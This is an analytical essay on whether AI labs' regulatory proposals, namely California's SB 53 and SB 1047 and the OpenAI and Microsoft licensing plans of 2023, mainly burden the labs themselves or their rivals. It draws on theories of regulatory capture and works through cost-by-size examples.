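# Whether regulations proposed by AI developers bind the proposer or mainly its rivals

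## The charge of keeping competitors out, and how to check it

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn that the technology could do great harm, and since 2023 they have proposed laws to govern it. Critics see a commercial motive. A rule that an established company can easily afford and a young one cannot will protect the established company, even if its backers wanted only safety. Economists use the broader term regulatory capture for cases where an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry instead of the public. Whether the criticism applies to a particular proposal depends largely on whether the cost would fall on the company that proposed it or mainly on its rivals.

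The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar". On October 14, 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

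Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller reply a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that harming startups would make no business sense because tens of thousands of them work with Anthropic. This second argument is weaker than the first, because a startup that builds a product on top of Claude is a customer, while a startup that trains its own model is a competitor. Both men spoke of the startup "ecosystem" without distinguishing between the two.

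Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. This counts against the idea that the law suits all the big companies, though it would be consistent with Anthropic hoping to gain on its closest peers. Most people in the dispute had a stake in it. Hoffman, who defended Anthropic, is a partner at a venture firm that has invested in it, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides, since Sacks and others on the White House AI team also came from moneyed technology interests.

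In August 2026, Sacks repeated on a podcast he cohosts that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Amodei answered on X that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and that give smaller competitors an advantage. He again cited the SB 53 exemption, and said the government testing Anthropic had argued for would be more rigorous for the leading models than for those behind them. Sacks replied that an agency for such testing would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such constraint. Kahn mostly took Amodei's side, but granted that big companies probably do find compliance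 easier, because they can spread its cost over more business.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that by September Sacks preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm a product has done, instead of an approval regime.

### Two older ideas about who wants regulation

Sacks's charge rests on a theory that the University of Chicago economist George Stigler published in 1971. Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule" regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated it with Stigler ever since.

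Stigler started from the fact that the state can compel people, which no private company can do. An industry might ask the state for cash, but cash attracts newcomers who then share it, so an industry with political power will usually prefer control over who may enter. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also noted that when trucks began to take freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

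Stigler's theory allows for small companies to gain from regulation, because he observed that politics gives them more weight than the market does. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas of 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. A small-company exemption in an AI law is therefore consistent with his theory, and cannot by itself clear the law's sponsors of trying to keep competitors out. Later economists do not fully accept Stigler's claim. A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of his article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argues that even rules that do good on balance can reduce competition. For example, drug companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective,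 and large firms can bear that expense far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to close or sell.

The other idea is that sincere and self-interested groups can support the same rule. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove expensive rules, but some feared he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut legal competitors one day a week. The two groups didn't have to deceive each other or even talk.

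Applied to AI, this gives a more careful accusation than Sacks's. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, calls many of them "undoubtedly sincere", and allows that people inside a company may share their worries. It argues that the resulting rules still tend to cost small firms more, and that they affect competition just as they would if the industry had lobbied for itself. The institute doesn't estimate that cost for any particular AI bill, but it seems right to separate motives from effects. Anthropic's proposals could harm competitors even if Amodei truly fears AI. A rule that Anthropic profits from could also still be a good one.

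### Studies of capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews on this question in January and February 2024. They spoke with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who watch the lobbying, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good law does not count.

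Most of the experts had the opposite worry from Sacks, that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three raised the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said developers had no reason yet to seek regulatory protection for a product they had not managed to sell at scale. That objection no longer applies, given a report relayed by Kahn that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter in a business where a single training run costs a billion dollars, which is a stronger objection today. A former congressional staffer described a subtler motive. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to meet the same standard.

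Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy as of early 2024, and Wei and colleagues warned against declaring capture while the debate continued. They also questioned whether some accusers were sincere, since companies make the charge when it suits them.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) worked from news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, officials who move into industry jobs, and "ethics washing", and marked each one they found in 100 articles. The researchers had collected 25 of these articles because they dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained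 none.

The arguments the team found most often opposed regulation. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. This agrees with the 2024 interviews and suggests that relatively few companies ask for strict rules. The figures should be treated with some caution, because the two people who marked each article often disagreed. Working separately, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. A mark also records only that someone made an argument, whether or not it was correct about the rule in question.

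Neither study can establish whether any particular rule is an example of regulatory capture. Interviews record what experts believe about the industry in general, and article counts depend on what Reuters chose to cover. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not show whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome. Both sets of evidence also predate SB 53. More fundamentally, the word "capture" presupposes agreement on what the public interest is, and the experts in the 2024 interviews named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Who pays for a rule is a narrower question that can largely be answered by reading the bill.

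### Terms and rivals

A few terms recur in nearly every proposal. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers produce a model by training it, a long computation that sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A compute threshold is a legal line based on the size of that computation, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the second ten times the first. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate whether a model exceeds one before anyone has tested it, though the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

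The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and the developer cannot take them back. Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission to build or release a model. Pre-release testing requires a check for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, before the public gets access. If the government can also block a model that fails, testing comes close to licensing.

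"Rivals" covers four groups, and a rule can help one while it hurts another.

- Peers are the other incumbents, the companies already established at the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are peers of one another.
- Challengers are smaller or newer developers trying to reach that level.
- Open-weight developers give up control of a model once they publish it, so a duty to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model may be impossible for them at any price.
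- Foreign firms, in this debate mostly Chinese ones, may escape an American rule altogether, or may be its target.

The groups overlap. DeepSeek, for instance, is a Chinese lab that publishes its weights. Amodei's defense in August 2026 was chiefly about challengers, and an exemption for low revenue does answer a complaint on their behalf. The exemption does much less for a large open-weight developer. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* presses the charge in the case of such developers, comparing Anthropic to a brand-name drug maker that designs the approval process for generics.

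### The cost check

Four questions turn the accusation into something a reader can look up or estimate. Together they make up the cost check.

1. Who is covered? The answer lies in the law's tests of compute, revenue or spending. A company that meets them is a covered developer.
2. What must each company do that it does not do already? Only this added cost counts. A duty to publish a safety plan costs little to a company that has published one for years.
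3. How does the cost vary with size? A fixed cost weighs more on a small company, while a cost that grows with revenue or with the number of models weighs more evenly. Delay belongs here too. A lab with one product may have nothing to sell while it waits for a test.
4. Who gains if a rival slows down or leaves? A company can come out ahead even from a rule that costs it money, provided its competitors lose more, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

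Suppose, using invented figures, that a law imposes a fixed cost of $10 million a year on every developer for staff, audits and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it, while a company with $100 million would pay 10%, which could be its whole profit. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company would pay nothing and the larger one would still pay $10 million.

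| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0 |
| $499 million | 2% | 0 |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The small company now pays nothing, which gives it an advantage over the giant. The burden is heaviest for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, which would pay 2% of its revenue, twenty times the giant's share. A company with $499 million in revenue would owe $10 million after winning one more $1 million contract. How much this matters depends on how fast the company grows. Amodei said Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion over nine months of 2025. A company growing that fast would see the cost fall from 1% of revenue to about 0.14% in the same period. A slow-growing company could remain near the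 threshold for years and would have good reason to stay under it.

The added cost of a rule also depends on what a company already does. If the giant already spends $8 million of the $10 million voluntarily, the rule adds $2 million, or 0.02% of its revenue. A peer of equal size that has done none of the work must spend the full $10 million. Neither cost would matter much to a company of that size, and the remark about billion-dollar training runs applies here, since $10 million is 1% of such a run. A rule would have to require far more than paperwork, or delay a release for months, to determine who could compete at the frontier.

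Sacks's most recent complaint is specific enough to check. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that on October 17, 2026, he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would set the frontier at 10^25 FLOP. He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The word "eventually" matters because a fixed compute threshold doesn't rise as chips get cheaper and training budgets grow, so companies well behind the leaders come to cross it. A revenue exemption would spare the smaller ones for a time, and a threshold that rose with the leading models would avoid most of the problem. With the bill's text and a list of recent training runs, anyone can count the companies above 10^25 FLOP today and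 roughly estimate the number in three years.

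## Licences for powerful models: the proposals of OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that companies like his should need a government license to build the most powerful models. Senator John Kennedy had asked the witnesses to name two or three rules they would make. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted safety standards, with tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that a regulator should be able to put a company out of business, Altman agreed.

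The written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was softer. It suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. Registration only requires a company to tell the government what it is doing, while licensing requires it to wait for approval.

Altman also told senators that a new law should not stop smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers working at a smaller scale, and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He added that smaller developers would still have to "comply with things", because a small model can also do great harm. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, rather than for what models could do at the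 time. Under that standard, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best product, would not have needed a license.

### Microsoft's two licenses

Nine days later Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call and added detail. Under Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model's risks, have its own staff and outside experts test it, and pass several checkpoints. Monitoring would continue after release. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and moving quickly to one based on capabilities. It offered to help governments choose the threshold and write the conditions for a licence.

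Microsoft proposed a second licence, for the data centres where developers build and run these models. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety engineering, and possibly for compliance with export controls. It would also have to verify its customers' identities, as banks do, and might have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Microsoft argued that data centres are a good place to enforce the rules because advanced models need so much specialised hardware.

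### How a license keeps companies out

Applying for a licence is probably the smallest obstacle. An applicant needs lawyers, safety staff, test results and auditors, but a company that can afford a frontier training run can usually pay for these too.

Waiting for approval is a more serious burden. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a regulator takes six months to approve a model. A challenger with no product spends $30 million a month on staff and rented chips, so it spends $180 million before its first sale. An incumbent waiting for the same approval has higher expenses, but it can keep selling its previous model. If that model is still the best available, the delay costs the incumbent little.

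Delay does affect incumbents when a rival wins approval first or when they sell in several countries. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman complained that OpenAI's new features often reached the European Union late because of the long process there (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He called this "extremely painful to users".

A regulator with the power to refuse licences could block a challenger that can afford to comply. Both companies' proposals covered the development of a model as well as its release, so a challenger might need permission before it had anything to show, and its investors would have to allow for the chance of a refusal. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a dangerous model than for refusing one that was never built. Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) gives an extreme example, reporting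 that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Revocation, by contrast, threatens only companies that already have a licence, and the largest has the most to lose. But a regulator might not be willing to shut down a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Altman's proposal to require licences only for models beyond GPT-4 was less one-sided than critics of licensing might expect. Challengers could have matched GPT-4 without a licence. OpenAI, like them, would have needed one to go further, and as the leader it would probably have applied first. It would have gained an advantage later if the regulator had based its requirements on the first applicant's methods and then held everyone else to them, which is why Microsoft's offer to help write the conditions matters.

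### Who owns the data centers

The second license would have favored a different group, the owners of the data centers that AI developers use. Microsoft (2024) listed the main owners as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and IBM, several large Chinese companies, and some smaller specialized entrants. A developer without a data center rents from one of them. Under the blueprint, it would have had to rent from a licensed owner or obtain a license for a site of its own. If licensing kept some owners out, or slowed the arrival of new ones, the remaining owners could charge more.

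Microsoft was well placed to qualify for a licence. Its Iowa complex, built solely for OpenAI, had more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, and it presumably had strong security already. The duty to report large training runs would also have put Microsoft, like Google, in the awkward role of reporting on customers who were also competitors, since both companies sell AI products.

Microsoft anticipated part of this objection. It wrote that developers would have several vendors to choose from and could build their own infrastructure if they met the standards. It also said that an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would not need a giant cloud company to run its AI. This is a fair answer to the charge that Microsoft wanted an exclusive franchise, but it helps small labs less because they can't afford to build their own frontier data centers. The enforcement argument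 is still good, since a regulator can find and inspect a few large data centers much more easily than it can track every developer.

### The objections, and where the line would be

At the 2023 hearing, Altman warned that regulation could impose a burden that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. Gary Marcus, a scientist who had founded two AI companies, supported a new agency but raised the same concern just after Altman, warning that heavy requirements could "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley doubted the idea of an agency because, he said, regulated industries usually end up controlling their agencies. He proposed letting people sue AI companies instead, the remedy Sacks came to prefer three years later.

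Some companies wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate those uses instead of the technology itself, and resisted the idea of a new agency. Aidan Gomez, who ran Cohere, a smaller developer that sells to businesses, told Axios in September 2023 that he wanted guidelines for uses such as medicine and law. He did not mention licenses, but he objected to letting extreme scenarios dominate the debate, and Altman had justified his licensing proposal by pointing to far more powerful future systems.

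Microsoft's plan would have been even harsher for open-weight developers. It would have allowed a powerful model to run only for permitted uses, in a licensed data center, with monitoring after release. Developers cannot enforce such terms on people who download their weights, so the license would have effectively banned publishing the weights of models above the threshold.

OpenAI and Microsoft replied that the licensing threshold would be too high to affect smaller companies. Microsoft said that it did not want to regulate the "rich ecosystem" of existing models, only the few at the frontier. But neither company said exactly where the threshold should be. Pressed for examples by Senator Jon Ossoff, Altman offered two capabilities off the cuff, helping to create new biological agents and persuading or manipulating people. The second could describe many ordinary chatbots, including the GPT-4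 generation that Altman meant to leave out.

A compute threshold would have been clearer, but Altman said it would have to move up or down as algorithms became more efficient. More efficient algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so a threshold tied to a fixed level of danger would tend to fall and cover smaller developers. The exemption might have protected those developers in 2023 but been much narrower a few years later.

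### What the companies did when rules came closer

OpenAI had already tried to soften a law that might have covered its existing products. In 2022 the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which would put strict duties, including human oversight and traceability, on AI systems it classed as "high risk". In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically fall into that class. The European Commission released the paper under freedom of information rules, and Perrigo (2023) reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

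OpenAI particularly opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also asked for permission to make safety updates without a lengthy new assessment, and for exemptions for some uses in schools and hiring. Microsoft and Google similarly lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, which were often smaller than the developers of general-purpose models.

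The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and set fewer duties for powerful general-purpose models. "They got what they asked for," a policy adviser at European Digital Rights told Perrigo. The documents do not prove that OpenAI's paper caused the change, since larger companies wanted much the same thing. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the draft had changed a lot since.

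This lobbying doesn't strictly contradict Altman's testimony eight months later, because OpenAI was resisting duties in Brussels on models it already sold, while the license Altman proposed in Washington was for models that did not yet exist. Someone could sincerely believe that only future systems were dangerous enough to need strict rules. But this position was also easier for OpenAI, since it delayed most of the regulatory burden.

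The 2025 hearing is harder to reconcile with the proposal. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Lima-Strong's summary, that Altman opposed making developers vet their systems before release, goes somewhat too far, because he could reject a heavy European process and still accept testing, and he told another senator that self-regulation was not enough. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and he had asked for one two years earlier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had written the foreword to the 2023 blueprint, told Cruz that the country should be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements". *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) still listed that blueprint as Microsoft's position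 in November 2026.

Altman's explanation was that he had learned more about how the world works and had grown more afraid of regulation going too far. Commentary collected by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* offered the less flattering guess that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The mood in Washington did change between 2023, when the senators wanted to hear about safety, and 2025, when the committee's chairman wanted to hear about beating China.

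Congress never created the agency, so OpenAI never had to apply to it for a licence. But the company benefited immediately from the proposal. After the 2023 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. When a proposal benefits a company without taking effect, it is weak evidence of what the company would accept. It is also weak evidence of a plan to shut out competitors. A company that wanted the licence mainly as a barrier would have had good reason to keep asking for it as more rivals appeared, but OpenAI stopped. Perhaps it decided that waiting for approval would hurt it more than delaying its rivals would help it, or perhaps it saw that the new administration would refuse.

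By September 2026 Altman was calling the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A company can volunteer for such a review without agreeing to let the government block a release.

### Cost check

| | License for models | License for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above an unspecified line, in 2023 probably OpenAI, Google and a few others | Operators of the sites that train or run those models, mostly large cloud companies |
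| What is the added cost? | For OpenAI, mainly delay and possible refusal, since it had spent over six months testing GPT-4 before release | For Microsoft, inspections, customer checks and reports to the regulator |
| How does it vary with size? | Delay hurts most where a company has nothing else to sell | Much of the cost is fixed, so large operators can spread it more widely |
| Who gains if a rival slows or leaves? | Companies with a strong model already on sale, and foreign developers outside the law's reach | Established data-center owners |

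The model licence would have placed real limits on OpenAI, probably before most of its rivals. It would have become a barrier to challengers if the threshold for needing a licence were lowered or if approvals were slow. The case against the data-centre licence is stronger, because Microsoft was already one of the largest data-centre owners when it proposed the licence, and its smaller competitors would have found one harder to get.

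## California's SB 1047: how developers acted when a strict bill was aimed at them

OpenAI and Microsoft never had to operate under the licenses they proposed in 2023, but a year later they and their peers faced a strict bill written by others. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three advocacy groups as sponsors. One was the action fund of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all signed the statement. Of the three companies, only Anthropic came to view the bill favorably, and only after legislators had amended it.

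### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became responsible for the result as its developer. From 2027 a state agency would revise the FLOP figures every year but could not change the dollar figures, which would rise only with inflation.

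The committee's staff estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computation needed for the bill to cover them. Meta's largest open-weight model, Llama 3.1, was released in July and had been trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

The bill's $100 million cost threshold kept it from covering more companies merely because chips got cheaper. In 2024, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly that much. If the price of computation halved, a developer could use 2×10^26 FLOP before the bill applied.

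Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill prohibited release if that risk was unreasonable. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

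Under SB 1047, a developer would decide for itself whether a model was safe enough to release, without needing a license from the state. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training computation, and 30% for later violations. For a $100 million training run, that means up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. A court could also award damages or order the developer to stop.

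### The opponents

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that national security risks such as biological weapons are a federal matter, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He did not call any of the bill's duties too expensive. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticizing the company's stance (DailyAI, *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*, 2024).

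Preferring federal rules is reasonable in itself, since one national standard is cheaper to follow than several state ones. But the federal bills Kwon offered as examples were far milder than the license Altman had requested fifteen months earlier. As Kwon described them, they would give the new US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to research computing and strengthen the AI workforce.

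Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a report carried by ThePrint. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) attributed opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta to fears that the bill might hamper innovation. Meta's complaint was more specific than OpenAI's. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they could not prevent. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reported his argument that this would discourage companies from releasing models openly and could leave only a handful of companies in the market. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted his objection to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

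Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that the bill would burden startups. Large companies have "armies of lawyers", it wrote, while a startup must pay for outside counsel. That is a sound general point about fixed costs, but the firm's claim that the bill would cover startups was weaker. It wrote that early-stage startups routinely exceed $100 million in training costs, citing as evidence that many had raised more than that from investors. But the bill measured the cost of computing for one model, not the money raised for a whole company. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3×10^25 FLOP, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and the firm's examples included models trained from scratch.

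The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, made a better argument about an early draft, which exempted "derivative" models (copies and modified versions of an existing model) from most of its duties. A company building on an incumbent's model would therefore have had an easier time than one training its own, and Chamber of Progress (2024) warned in April that this would freeze "model innovation in its place". In June the Assembly committee proposed making developers responsible for both their models and the derivatives. That reduced the advantage of building on an incumbent's model, but it confirmed Meta's greatest fear, that it would be responsible for what strangers did with its weights.

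Small companies were on both sides. The committee's list of supporters included Elicit, Depict.ai and several other young firms. Elon Musk also cautiously supported the bill. He had signed a 2023 call to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and had since founded xAI, which was building large models.

### What Anthropic asked for and got

In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as written and would commit to supporting it only if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It wanted the state to let companies write their own safety protocols, and to hold them liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. On August 15, another Assembly committee passed the bill with major amendments that responded to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*.

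| Anthropic's request | Did it succeed? | Whose burden was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Mostly; another agency took over some of its powers | All covered developers |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Mostly; the attorney general could still seek court orders | All covered developers |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Yes | Executives of covered developers |
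| Remove a duty to publish uniform prices | Yes | Sellers of covered models and large cloud companies |
| Count fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly; $10 million | Companies adapting someone else's model |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | No | Cloud companies and their largest customers |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | No; 72 hours | All covered developers |
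| Drop whistleblower rules for contractors | No | Covered developers and their contractors |

Most of these changes would have reduced the burden on Anthropic and its peers, the companies most likely to train a covered model. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reported that the amendments left the state with less power over AI labs. This was ordinary lobbying for lighter rules, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep competitors out, because a company with that plan would want the rules to stay strict. The fine-tuning threshold also helped startups directly, since few of them spend $10 million adapting a model.

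The bill's pricing rule would have required developers of covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices and avoid anticompetitive treatment of customers. Anthropic correctly said the rule was unrelated to catastrophic risk, and warned that it could have unintended effects on the market. But small buyers were most likely to benefit from the rule and Anthropic was a seller, so its objection is hard to separate from its commercial interest.

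The duties that survived also resembled what Anthropic already did. It had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for testing models and adding safeguards as the models become more dangerous, and told legislators that this had proved a reasonable burden. Its July letter listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer called Magic as companies with similar frameworks, but not Meta. This fits the motive that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, which is wanting the law to require what a company already does. However, audits, liability and the state's power to seek an injunction went beyond Anthropic's existing practice.

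On August 21, the day of OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) called the burden feasible "for companies like ours" and said the bill would largely exempt smaller ones. Amodei agreed with OpenAI that federal rules might be best in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Anthropic (2025) still criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047 when it endorsed SB 53, the narrower law that followed.

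### Whether the leaders wanted a barrier

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, even though they may have had reasons to support it. Fortune (2024) reported in July that opponents said the bill would concentrate AI in a few rich companies. If they were right, those companies had a good reason to back it. The exemption for cheaper models would also have made supporting a costly law easier to defend publicly, because the companies could have assured small firms that it did not apply to them.

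This is strong evidence against the idea that large developers welcome any strict safety law. It is weaker evidence about whether they would welcome a law that kept rivals out, because SB 1047 would have done little to keep them out. Most startups were exempt. The only challengers it could have covered were about to spend more than $100 million on computation for a single model, so an auditor's fee would hardly have stopped them. An incumbent hoping for protection from rivals would have taken on new duties and liability and gained little.

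OpenAI's position is the most revealing, since it had asked for something stricter than SB 1047. It may have objected only to a state acting on its own. But companies dislike laws that expose them to lawsuits, and this simpler explanation fits OpenAI and Google equally well.

### Meta and the open-weight developers

Meta had another reason to object, because people who download Llama can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, and Meta probably cannot stop them. Understanding AI concluded that, from the point of view of Meta's lawyers, the safest course would be for the company to stop publishing models above the bill's threshold.

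Even the committee's staff, who supported the bill and insisted that its requirements were "not onerous", wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety across the range of fine-tuning the bill covered. The bill held the original developer responsible until someone else's fine-tuning reached nearly a third of the computation used to train a model at the bill's threshold. The staff noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behavior after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. Leaked figures, which the staff treated with caution, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

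Later amendments made this less severe. In the final text, the shutdown duty applied only to models and copies under the developer's control, so developers didn't need to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded. They had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" required by the June version. The final definition of a derivative was oddly worded and, read literally, included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that worried Meta. But developers would still have had to assess how people might alter their models after release, and nobody knows whether a court would have found that Meta took reasonable care if it published the weights at all.

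Many opponents remained unconvinced. In an August 23 letter published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), a coalition argued that the liability would prevent companies from open-sourcing large models. Earlier that month, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which promote open AI development, had sent legislators their own letter of concern. The bill also mattered to startups that never trained a covered model, because many build on open weights they could not afford to produce. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in such startups and in open-source developers, so its opposition makes sense even though its claims about the thresholds were mistaken.

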